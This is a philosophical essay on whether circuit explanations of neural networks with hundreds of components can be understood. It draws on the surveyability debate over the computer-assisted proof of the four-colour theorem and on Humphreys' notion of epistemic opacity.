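# Can an explanation of a neural network be too large to understand? Surveyability and circuits with hundreds of components

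## Circuit explanations and the problem of their size

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. One common result is a circuit explanation, in which a researcher identifies some of the network's parts and the connections between them, then states what each part does and how they jointly produce one behaviour, such as completing an acronym or adding two numbers.

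Some of these explanations are very large. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method from the AI company Anthropic for drawing an "attribution graph" of the steps by which a language model arrives at one piece of output for one prompt. Even after they prune the parts with little influence, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they call "too much information to interpret all at once". The graph is meant to help people understand the model, so if nobody can take it in, it is fair to ask whether anyone understands the model better for having it.

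### What a transformer computes

Most current work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, and these compute something from the vectors and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the process as a running sum. At any layer, the vector for a given position in the text equals

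starting vector + everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. That vector is the sum of what each part of the network added, which makes circuits much easier to find because one can measure each part's contribution. The contributions are not independent, though, since later parts compute theirs from what earlier parts added.

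An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a "query" for the position that receives the information, and a "key" and a "value" for each position that might supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands that position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and converts the result back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the activity of one neuron.

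Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is either a direction in the network's activity or a unit that a second network has learned from that activity. It responds to a recognisable kind of input or promotes a kind of output. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might raise the score of the token "DAG". A "component" is any part that an explanation names, whether an attention head, a neuron, a feature or a group of these.

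### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that a researcher proposes as the cause of a given behaviour. Some circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the learned numbers that connect one part to another, to be zero. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. In one of these networks, a neuron in the earliest MLP block is active at an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to carry the type of mark to the point where the string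 must close. Gao and colleagues show the whole circuit, with its 12 nodes and 9 edges, in one diagram.

Gao and colleagues' evidence that these components matter comes from ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. Researchers usually do this by replacing the component's activity with its average over many texts. Setting the activity to zero is simpler but can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The network still did the task when Gao and colleagues ablated everything except the circuit, but its performance fell severely when they ablated only the circuit.

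Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put numbers on both tests. One of their tasks is the agreement of verbs with subjects. After "The parents", the network should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the size of that preference. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole network:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the whole network − score with everything ablated)

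Suppose the whole network prefers "are" by 5 points, the fully ablated network by 1 point, and the circuit alone by 4.6 points. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.9. Arora and colleagues also test completeness, which is whether the circuit contains every component the network uses for the task. They ablate the circuit and put the remaining network's score into the same formula. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness. It scores 0 for completeness, because ablating it lowers the preference for "are" as much as ablating the whole network does.

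A fall in performance after ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it does, so a researcher could find exactly the right 12 nodes and describe them wrongly. A small fall can understate the component's importance, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation to the average is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

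### Why size has no single measure

The size of a circuit depends on what one counts as a component. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 234 components at a coarse level of division and 239,616 if one counts the neurons in the MLP blocks. An explanation that names only one MLP block can therefore look small even though the block contains thousands of neurons.

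The size of a circuit also depends on where researchers measure and how they count, though such choices don't change the network or its behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activity of neurons inside the MLP blocks than when they used the blocks' outputs. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They also count the same neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes, whereas another researcher might count it as one.

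Researchers can also make a circuit smaller by grouping or omitting parts. Ameisen and colleagues merge three features that respond to the word "Digital" into one "supernode", because only the initial D matters for the acronym. For another acronym prompt, they report 236 nodes or 27, depending on how much they prune. Gao and colleagues draw a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges for counting nested brackets. Their account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges of their own.

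Then there are the connections. Among n components there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Four components make 6 pairs. The 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit make 66, of which only 9 are connected, so a node has 1.5 neighbours on average. Now take a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, which is within the range that Ameisen and colleagues describe. It has 44,850 possible pairs, nearly half of them connected, and the average node has about 133 neighbours. The second graph has 25 times as many nodes as the first but over 2,000 times as many edges. For a person trying to follow what affects what, the number of edges is probably the more serious obstacle.

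A different measure of an explanation's size is the length of the shortest adequate description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. On their account, we understand a series of observations when we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. By this measure, 300 components that all follow one rule could make a smaller explanation than 30 that follow none. However, short descriptions are not always easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a computer file does not obviously make its contents easier to understand.

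In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one correct unit for explaining a neural network. Biologists explain living things in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these levels is uniquely the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues think the same holds for neural networks. If they are right, we cannot say how large an explanation is until we choose a unit. I do not think this means the problem of size is only an artifact of how we count, since choosing larger units often reduces the number of parts only by moving the detail inside them.

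### Checking, grasping and using

When people ask whether a large explanation is understandable, they may have any of three questions in mind:

- Can someone check each part?
- Can anyone grasp the whole together, including how the parts fit?
- Can someone use the explanation to answer new questions about the network?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made a similar distinction between checking and grasping, but for models rather than explanations of them. A model is "decomposable" if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, and "simulatable" if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. But Lipton also describes simulatability as the ability to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, which is different because a person can work through a long calculation line by line without ever having the whole of it in mind. Lipton's example of decision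 trees also shows that a model can be much larger than the calculation for a single case. A tree of yes-or-no questions ten levels deep can contain 1,023 questions, but reaching an answer for any one case takes only ten of them.

Checking the parts is harder than it may sound. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could characterise the feature exactly because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't test every relevant input for a feature related to refusing harmful requests.

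The bracket circuit is a good example of using an explanation to predict a network's behavior. The network has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the network to the wrong answer. Long lists did cause this error in both the isolated circuit and the full network, as well as in ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues needed to know about the averaging step to make this prediction, but they didn't need the 48 neurons they had left out.

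So someone can use an explanation without grasping all of it. A reader may also take in a whole diagram at a glance and still predict badly, because the diagram omits something that matters for the new case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding a network's mechanisms as the ability to use knowledge of them to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals.

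### An opaque network and an opaque explanation

Philosophers of science call a computation opaque, roughly, when it has more relevant steps than a human can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the term this way for computer simulations. It also applies to neural networks, even though nothing in them is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd it is that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can alter the network exactly at any point, yet do not understand how it does what it does.

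A circuit explanation is supposed to make a neural network understandable, but it may have too many steps to be understood itself. Lipton noticed the same problem with methods known for their clarity. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

An explanation's size need not grow with the size of the network. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six language models and finds that larger models are not simply harder to interpret. Where several attention heads share one set of keys and values, circuits concentrate in one or two heads and break cleanly under ablation. In models of similar size where each head has its own keys and values, circuits are diffuse. The study covers only three types of circuit, but it is enough to show that a network with billions of weights does not necessarily need an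 enormous explanation. A small network can also yield an enormous graph. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on an 18-layer model, and their graphs can have millions of edges before pruning, even for short prompts.

### The argument from size

The worry about large circuit explanations can now take the form of an argument:

1. Some circuit explanations are large, with hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections.
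2. A person can grasp only a little at once, and far less than this.
3. To understand a behaviour through an explanation, a person must grasp the whole explanation at once.
4. Therefore, these explanations give no one understanding of the behaviours they explain.

The argument is only that the explanation is too large for anyone to hold in mind, and it allows that the explanation may be entirely correct. Some critics attack the field more broadly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour and blames a flawed foundational assumption.

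Some explanations are clearly large, although their exact size depends on the unit counted, and they may well get larger. Gao and colleagues expect that their method, which produced the 12-node circuit, would produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviours in more capable models. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, while many behaviours of interest extend over long passages.

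How much people can grasp is a psychological question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as one item. Someone who has learned to see forty features as a single group may have only one thing to keep in mind instead of forty.

The requirement to grasp the whole explanation at once is the most disputable step. Anyone who agrees with Sharkey and colleagues that understanding an explanation means being able to use it will reject this requirement, because the prediction about long lists did not depend on keeping every neuron in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also resist the conclusion. The strong form of their conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, implies that people could understand even very capable AI systems if they had enough time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought. They offer no proof of the conjecture, and they accept that human memory is limited. If it is true,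 either a person can understand an explanation without having all of it in mind at once, or researchers can replace the large explanation with a shorter one that keeps what matters.

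## The four-colour theorem and the demand that a proof be surveyable

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that no person could check in full. The theorem states that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour, where countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. They had used a computer for a large part of the work. Philosophers soon began to argue about whether a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it or take it in.

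### How the proof works

Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) traces the strategy to a failed attempt by Alfred Kempe in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map. The aim is to show that this smallest exception cannot exist.

The proof of the four-colour theorem uses a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries. The list must be "unavoidable", meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from it. Each configuration must also be "reducible", meaning that one can extend any four-colouring of the rest of the map to the configuration, sometimes after swapping colours elsewhere. If some maps needed more than four colours, the smallest of them couldn't contain a reducible configuration, because one could remove the configuration,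 colour the smaller map with four colours, and extend the colouring back. But that map would have to contain a configuration from the list, because the list is unavoidable, so no map needs more than four colours.

Kempe's list consisted of countries with two, three, four or five sides. The list is unavoidable for maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, and these are the only maps one needs to consider. But Kempe's argument that the five-sided country is reducible contained a mistake, which Percy Heawood pointed out 11 years later. Mathematicians then looked for larger configurations to replace the five-sided country.

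One of these, the Birkhoff diamond, consists of four five-sided countries with a ring of six countries around them. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after some swaps, so the diamond is reducible. A patient person can check all this, but the number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring. A ring of ten countries has 2,461, and a ring of 14, the largest size that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291.

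Mathematicians show that a list is unavoidable by a method called discharging. On a map where every country has at least five sides, each country with k sides starts with a charge of 6 − k, so a five-sided country has 1, a six-sided country has 0 and a seven-sided country has −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that such a map must contain either two adjacent five-sided countries or a five-sided country next to a six-sided one. Suppose it contains neither. Then every neighbour of a five-sided country has at least seven sides. Each five-sided country now gives a fifth of its charge to each of its five neighbours, which leaves every five-sided and six-sided country with a charge of zero. A seven-sided country could end up above zero only if at least six of its seven neighbours had five sides, but then two of those would be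 adjacent, contrary to the assumption. An eight-sided country starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays below zero, and countries with more sides end up even lower. No country therefore has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

Wernicke's proof has one rule for moving charge and fits in a paragraph, whereas Appel and Haken ended up with 487 rules. They examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries by hand, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. If the computer had not shown that a configuration was reducible after 90 minutes (30 on a faster machine), they dropped it and looked for replacements. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations. Their first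 list had 1,936 configurations, the version they published in 1977 had 1,482, and they later reduced it to 1,405.

The part they did by hand was enormous too. Laurel Appel, one of the children the two men recruited to help, spent a month checking the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she could correct all but 50 on the spot. The remaining repairs took five days. Haken found it reassuring that so many mistakes did so little damage. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, the two men could usually find others to replace it.

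### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could accept this proof only by changing what they meant by "proof". Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, sets out the argument in detail. It starts from Tymoczko's view that proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. A proof is surveyable if a competent mathematician can check it, even if the checking takes months. It is formalisable if someone could rewrite it as a sequence of lines in a formal system, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Hardly anyone writes proofs this way, because they would become far too long. In practice mathematicians believe that a formal proof exists because they have surveyed an informal one.

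Appel and Haken's proof has some of these features but not all. It convinced most mathematicians, and most of them think a formal version exists. But nobody has surveyed the step showing that every configuration on the list is reducible. Mathematicians have surveyed the rest of the argument, but for this step they rely on a report of a computer program's result. To believe the report, they have to believe that the machine worked and the program was right, and Tymoczko pointed out that their evidence for this is at least partly empirical. The theorem would then be the first that mathematicians know a posteriori, that is, through experience. Tymoczko inferred that mathematics uses experiments, as natural science does, and is open to the same kinds of error.

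Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius named Simon. Simon has proved many theorems that other Martians can prove for themselves. For others, he reports only that the proof is too long to give and that he has verified it. The Martians come to trust him so much that they write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had the same logical form. If we accept appeals to computers but not to Simon, the reason must be our better evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence isn't a surveyable proof either.

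Womack answers that we know how computers work and have no idea how Simon does. This is reasonable for Appel and Haken's program, which carried out a procedure they had written and could explain. It would be less convincing for a neural network that output a theorem without a checkable proof. Still, the reply concerns how good our evidence is and doesn't show that the evidence is purely mathematical, which Tymoczko denied.

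Philosophers later applied the argument outside mathematics, as Durán and Formanek did in their work on computer simulation. Within mathematics, it drew several replies almost immediately.

### Whether surveying is part of a proof

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how we check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his point that a good mathematician's proof doesn't become a proof in a different sense of the word just because a reader can't follow it. Teller thought the same held when a computer produces a proof that no mathematician can follow. People already check proofs with pencil and paper, calculators and tables of logarithms, and a computer extends these means.

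Teller seems right about the word "proof". Tymoczko must have meant surveyable in practice, since a person with unlimited time could work through every colouring. But then, as Womack objects, whether an argument is a proof depends on human biology. An argument that takes 59 years to check might be a proof while one that takes 61 is not, and medical progress could make the second a proof even though the argument stayed the same.

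This doesn't refute Tymoczko's claim about knowledge. Even if surveying is only a way of checking, people know a theorem by checking its proof, so a different way of checking may give them a different kind of knowledge. According to Secco and Pereira, the logician Dag Prawitz takes roughly this position. He agrees that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but he doesn't treat the empirical element as a reason for doubt, because he thinks a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's.

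Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected instead that the empirical element was nothing new. Their example was a proof that Tymoczko regarded as purely a priori, Gauss's proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. If the numbers from 1 to 50 are written in a row, with those from 100 down to 51 beneath them, each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, and 50 × 101 is 5,050. Detlefsen and Luker argued that to be certain of the answer, one has to be certain that the method is sound, that one's procedure implements it correctly, that whoever did the calculation followed the procedure, and that the answer reported is the one they obtained. One has to believe the same things about Appel and Haken's computer.

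If this is right, Tymoczko was wrong to think that the four-colour theorem was the first to be partly empirical. But this reply is awkward for anyone who wants mathematics to be free of experience, because it makes Gauss's sum partly empirical too. The two cases also differ greatly in degree, since anyone can redo Gauss's sum in a minute, whereas Appel and Haken's calculation needed a machine that few people at the time could use.

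Margarita Levin asked what Tymoczko would say if the population of China did the calculations by hand, each person doing a small share. Nobody could survey the result. If Tymoczko accepted it as a traditional proof, he would find it hard to explain why a computer's work was different. If he rejected it, his objection would be that the proof was too long for one person, whether or not a computer produced it. Of all the replies, this one is the most relevant to neural networks, because it separates the size of an argument from the use of a machine to produce it. A circuit explanation that a team of people worked out by hand could still be too large for any member of the team to survey.

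Tyler Burge offered a more general defence of relying on what one hasn't checked, based on the notion of "entitlement". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a person can be entitled to a belief without having reasons for it, or even being able to understand what warrants it. Burge argued in 1993 that we are entitled in this way to accept what other people say, and that this entitlement can be purely a priori. In 1998 he took up computer proof as part of the same project, but he later came to regard the a priori part as a large mistake. To accept someone's word one must first hear or read it, so the warrant is always at least minimally empirical. The same presumably applies to reading a printout. On Burge's later view, then, a mathematician may know the four-colour theorem without surveying its proof, but Tymoczko was right that this knowledge partly depends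 on experience. So does knowledge of any theorem that one has only read about in a textbook.

### Checking the steps and grasping the whole

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in "survey". Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses the word sometimes for seeing a proof at a glance and sometimes for verifying it step by step. Tymoczko observes that no computer has printed out the whole reducibility check, which suggests that a printout would help, but then admits that it would be of little use to anyone.

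Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguishes local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if one can verify its steps by following a procedure, and globally surveyable if one can grasp that the steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. A student may confirm every line of a proof and still not see how the lines add up to the conclusion. Appel and Haken's proof presents roughly the reverse situation, because many people can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would settle the question, but nobody can verify by hand that the list in the proof is unavoidable and all its configurations are reducible.

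The second case has limited significance, because grasping the plan of a proof is easier than grasping the proof. Someone who knows only the plan doesn't know why these particular 1,482 configurations are enough. Whether knowing the plan counts as global surveyability depends on whether "the whole" includes the configurations or only the reasoning that connects them. The same uncertainty applies to any claim to understand a large circuit as a whole from a short summary.

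Local surveyability is also ambiguous. A person can examine any one colouring in the reducibility check, since each is a small puzzle, but nobody can examine all of them. Heinrich Heesch, who developed much of the method that Appel and Haken used, lectured on the problem in Kiel in the late 1940s. Haken remembered hearing that about 500 configurations had already been checked by hand, at about one a day, and that perhaps 10,000 would be needed. Heesch was optimistic about the rest, but the later ones would have been far larger, and a single one could have taken years.

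In *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, Lamberov (2024) adds an intermediate "mesoscopic" type, in which a reader grasps elementary steps as a group with the help of geometric intuition. This is probably closer to how people read long proofs than either of Bassler's types. They take in a lemma or a diagram as a unit and move on to the next, rarely holding the whole proof in view and not attending to each inference separately. Whether this works for a circuit depends on whether its components fall into groups that a person can take in as units.

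### The proofs that followed

In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through Appel and Haken's argument. Wilson reports that they were less worried about the computer's work than about the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand and nobody had independently checked in full. After a week they gave up and decided to find their own proof, which took a year. It used the same general approach, but with 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for both the configurations and the discharging because they considered it more reliable than people for work of this length.

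This made the theorem more certain, because anyone could now run the whole check on a home computer in a few hours. The proof was also easier to understand, if only because a person can study 32 rules more easily than 487. But it did little to explain the theorem. After the proof appeared, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

In 2004 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier produced a machine-checked proof based on the approach of Robertson's team. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every line of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from what came before by the rules of the system. Gonthier used a checker called Coq to check about 60,000 lines. Earlier computer proofs had required people to trust programs written specially for the problem, whereas a proof checker lets them place most of their trust in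 one general-purpose program that many people use for other theorems.

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what it should. Gonthier therefore had to begin by defining "map" and "four-colourable" in formal terms. A person can read and assess those definitions, even though the 60,000 lines that follow are too many to survey. The formal proof made the theorem much more certain, but its effect on understanding is harder to judge. Gonthier must have learned a good deal from spelling out every step, but someone who merely hears that Coq accepted the proof learns nothing about why maps need only four colours.

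A proof with a shorter list of configurations isn't always simpler. Some configurations are reducible only after one modifies them, and in 2008 John Steinberger found a proof that avoids these and uses only more straightforward ones. It needs 2,832 configurations, about four times as many as the proof by Robertson's team. Which proof is easier to understand depends on whether the reader prefers fewer cases or more uniform ones.

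Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* describes the most recent proof, which six researchers, including Mikkel Thorup and Carsten Thomassen, posted in March 2026. It is longer still, with a list of 8,202 configurations. The researchers wanted the proof to yield a faster way of colouring maps. The 1997 proof by Robertson's team includes a colouring method that takes about n² steps for a map with n countries, because it searches for and removes one configuration at a time. The new method removes many at once and takes about n log n steps. For a map with a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a million million, ignoring constant factors.

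Many configurations can be removed at once only if they don't interfere with one another, so the researchers needed a large supply. They looked in "flat" regions, where every country has exactly six neighbours. Earlier proofs focused on regions where countries have fewer neighbours, because reducibility is easier to prove there. In their search, the researchers found structure in maps that mathematicians had not known about, and they are now trying to use it to colour maps on other surfaces, such as a torus.

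So this proof, with a list 13 times as long as the one from 1997, improved understanding of the structure of maps and how to colour them quickly. It added little certainty, since Gonthier's check had already left little doubt. But Thomassen, who helped to write the proof, still wants a simple reason why four colours are enough, preferably one that doesn't need a computer.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

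Many mathematicians accepted Appel and Haken's result but disliked the proof. The mathematician and writer Ian Stewart complained that it made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because it exhibits an unavoidable list of reducible configurations without explaining why one exists. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, reports a blunter remark by Paul Halmos, that "we don't learn anything from the proof". William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth, and that mathematicians wanted a proof people could understand.

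In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists drew a similar distinction in a statement about AI, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but regarded solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Gauss's sum gives a small example of what is missing. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time proves that the total is 5,050 just as well as pairing them does, and a computer could check the addition instantly. But to sum the numbers from 1 to 1,000, someone who had only the long addition would have to do another one, while someone who knew about the pairs would see at once that there are 500 of them, each adding up to 1,001, for a total of 500,500. The pairing explains the answer partly because it applies to cases that the original calculation didn't cover.

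Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's proof was too long for anyone to grasp all the details and that it seemed to have no structure. A proof can have either fault without the other. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one would fit on a page but obscure the pattern, while a proof with thousands of cases might follow an obvious pattern throughout. Edward Swart, another mathematician who worked on the problem, defended Appel and Haken by pointing out that if their proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof by exhaustion, which lists all the cases and checks each one. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the computer, but it doesn't make the proof more explanatory. Even a proof with five unrelated cases may leave readers wondering what the cases have in common.

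There may be no short proof of this type. Wilson notes that any unavoidable list of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least 12 countries, and a ring of that size has 22,144 colourings. A proof that a person could survey would therefore probably need a new idea, not just a better selection of configurations. Similarly, researchers may be unable to shorten an explanation of a neural network if they keep the same units.

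### From proofs to circuits

The distinction between local and global surveyability also applies well to circuits. At a minute per edge, one person could inspect all 20,000 edges of the 300-node graph from the previous section in about 333 hours, or a little over eight weeks of full-time work. That is tedious but possible, whereas checking just one of Appel and Haken's harder configurations would take years. For a circuit of this size, the more serious question is whether anyone could see how 20,000 connections together produce the behaviour. A minute may also be too short to find out what a component does, as Ameisen and colleagues found with their addition feature.

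Teller's point also applies to circuit explanations, which, like proofs, can be correct even if nobody is able to check them. But proofs can do without human surveyors because a proof checker can replace them. It checks whether each step follows from the rules, and anyone who runs the same proof through the same checker will get the same answer. The whole proof is valid if each of its 60,000 lines is.

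Circuits have no such test, except in some very small networks that researchers have been able to prove things about. An ablation test gives a graded score that depends on the experimenter's choices. In the earlier example of verb agreement, the fully ablated network scored 1 and faithfulness was 0.9. If another way of ablating components gave the fully ablated network a score of −3, while the circuit alone still scored 4.6 and the whole network 5, faithfulness would be (4.6 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.95. Neither 0.9 nor 0.95 is the true value. The researcher also has to choose the texts, the measure of the behaviour and the score that is good enough, whereas a proof is either valid or not and needs no such threshold.

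The tests also differ in what they cover. A proof checker examines the reasoning itself, whereas swapping the descriptions of two attention heads in a circuit explanation would not change its faithfulness. Researchers can test the descriptions by using them to predict what the network will do in new cases, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists of brackets. Such tests are valuable, but they provide empirical evidence, which Tymoczko thought had entered mathematics with the computer. In the study of neural networks, this kind of evidence is normal and uncontroversial.

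This makes it harder to excuse a circuit explanation that no one can grasp. Mathematicians who don't understand why four colours are enough can still be as certain of the theorem as they could want, and can use it to prove other things. Researchers who don't understand a large circuit have a list of components and a score that applies to particular texts and a particular ablation method. They may be able to use the list to predict or change what the network does, but they wanted the circuit in order to understand how the network works.

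## Humphreys' essential epistemic opacity and its critics

Scientists also rely on calculations that nobody can check by hand, mostly in computer simulations of things such as the climate. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) gave the best-known account of what people fail to know in such cases. He was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys thought they do raise new problems, because they push people away from the centre of science. He also thought it unfortunate that the question of whether "proof" had changed its meaning had distracted early writers on computer-assisted mathematics.

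Humphreys calls the resulting problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities the "anthropocentric predicament". Philosophers had long asked how people can know the world from a human point of view, but they were thinking of theories and models made to suit human minds. A simulation has to suit the computer as well. Humphreys finds fully automated science more interesting philosophically, but he limits his discussion to the "hybrid scenario", in which people and machines do science together, because he expects that to be the situation in the near term. Research on circuits fits this scenario, since a computer produces the graph and a person is supposed to learn from it.

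### The two definitions

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X doesn't know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at t. He calls it *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

The agent matters because one person may know what another doesn't, and the time matters because people learn, so a process can be opaque to someone on Monday and not on Friday. The second definition doesn't mention a time. As San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, it depends only on the agent's capacities, which we assume stay the same, and not on how much the agent has learned.

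The word "all" makes the first definition very easy to satisfy. If a process has a million relevant elements, it is opaque to someone who knows 999,999 of them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes a less strict passage from 2004, in which Humphreys called simulations opaque because *most* of their steps are not open to inspection. By the 2009 definition, almost everything is opaque to almost everyone, so the interesting claim is the one about impossibility.

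Humphreys doesn't define "epistemically relevant", except to remark that what counts depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Philosophers also disagree about whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens inside it to trust what it displays. Much of the later criticism concerns this gap in the definition.

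### What "impossible" means

Humphreys claims that no person or group of people can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. It is logically possible for a person to work through a climate simulation with a pencil, and the philosopher Manfred Stöckler, whom Humphreys quotes, wrote that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. Humphreys thinks such remarks miss the point. What matters to him is what people can actually do, because scientists use simulations to apply theories in practice to cases that would otherwise be out of reach. A weather forecast that takes longer to calculate than the weather takes to arrive is useless, even if the calculation is possible in principle.

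*Solving the Black Box Problem*, a 2019 paper on explainable AI, takes Humphreys' notion of possibility to depend on an agent's limited time, money and computing power. It concludes that better tools for analysing a system can reduce what is impossible to know about it. This reading is hard to reconcile with the idea that essential opacity comes from the agent's nature, because a larger budget changes what a person can find out without changing human nature.

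Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject several senses of "impossible" in Humphreys' definition. Logical possibility is too permissive. Metaphysical possibility would require a theory of human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and physical possibility depends on which physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which people have finite time, space and mental capacities. This reading doesn't set an exact limit, but few simulations come near it.

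### Opacity as a failure to survey

Durán and Formanek also try to specify the relevant elements. They treat a computation as a justification for its result, much as a proof justifies a theorem, and take the relevant elements to be the steps of that justification. A process is then opaque to an agent who doesn't have access to all the steps and can't survey them. An agent may lack access because the computer generates and discards steps too quickly for anyone to follow. Even someone with a record of every step may be unable to check them all. Durán and Formanek take the idea of surveyability from the debate about proofs, where Tymoczko had raised it, and call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time. How much time is acceptable depends on the agent.

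Durán and Formanek's definition makes better sense if a process is opaque to anyone who either lacks access to its steps or can't survey them. Taken literally, the definition requires both failures, so neural networks would not count as opaque, because researchers can read off every weight and every intermediate number. Durán and Formanek can't have meant that, since they stress that having access to the steps is different from being able to survey them. If either failure is enough, a neural network is opaque to researchers because they can't survey its steps.

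The number of steps also depends on what the agent already knows. A half-adder is a small electronic circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works doesn't have to follow the signals inside it every time, and may count its result as a single step. Durán and Formanek say that a program that only prints "hello world" isn't opaque to such a person, even though running it involves a great deal of electronics.

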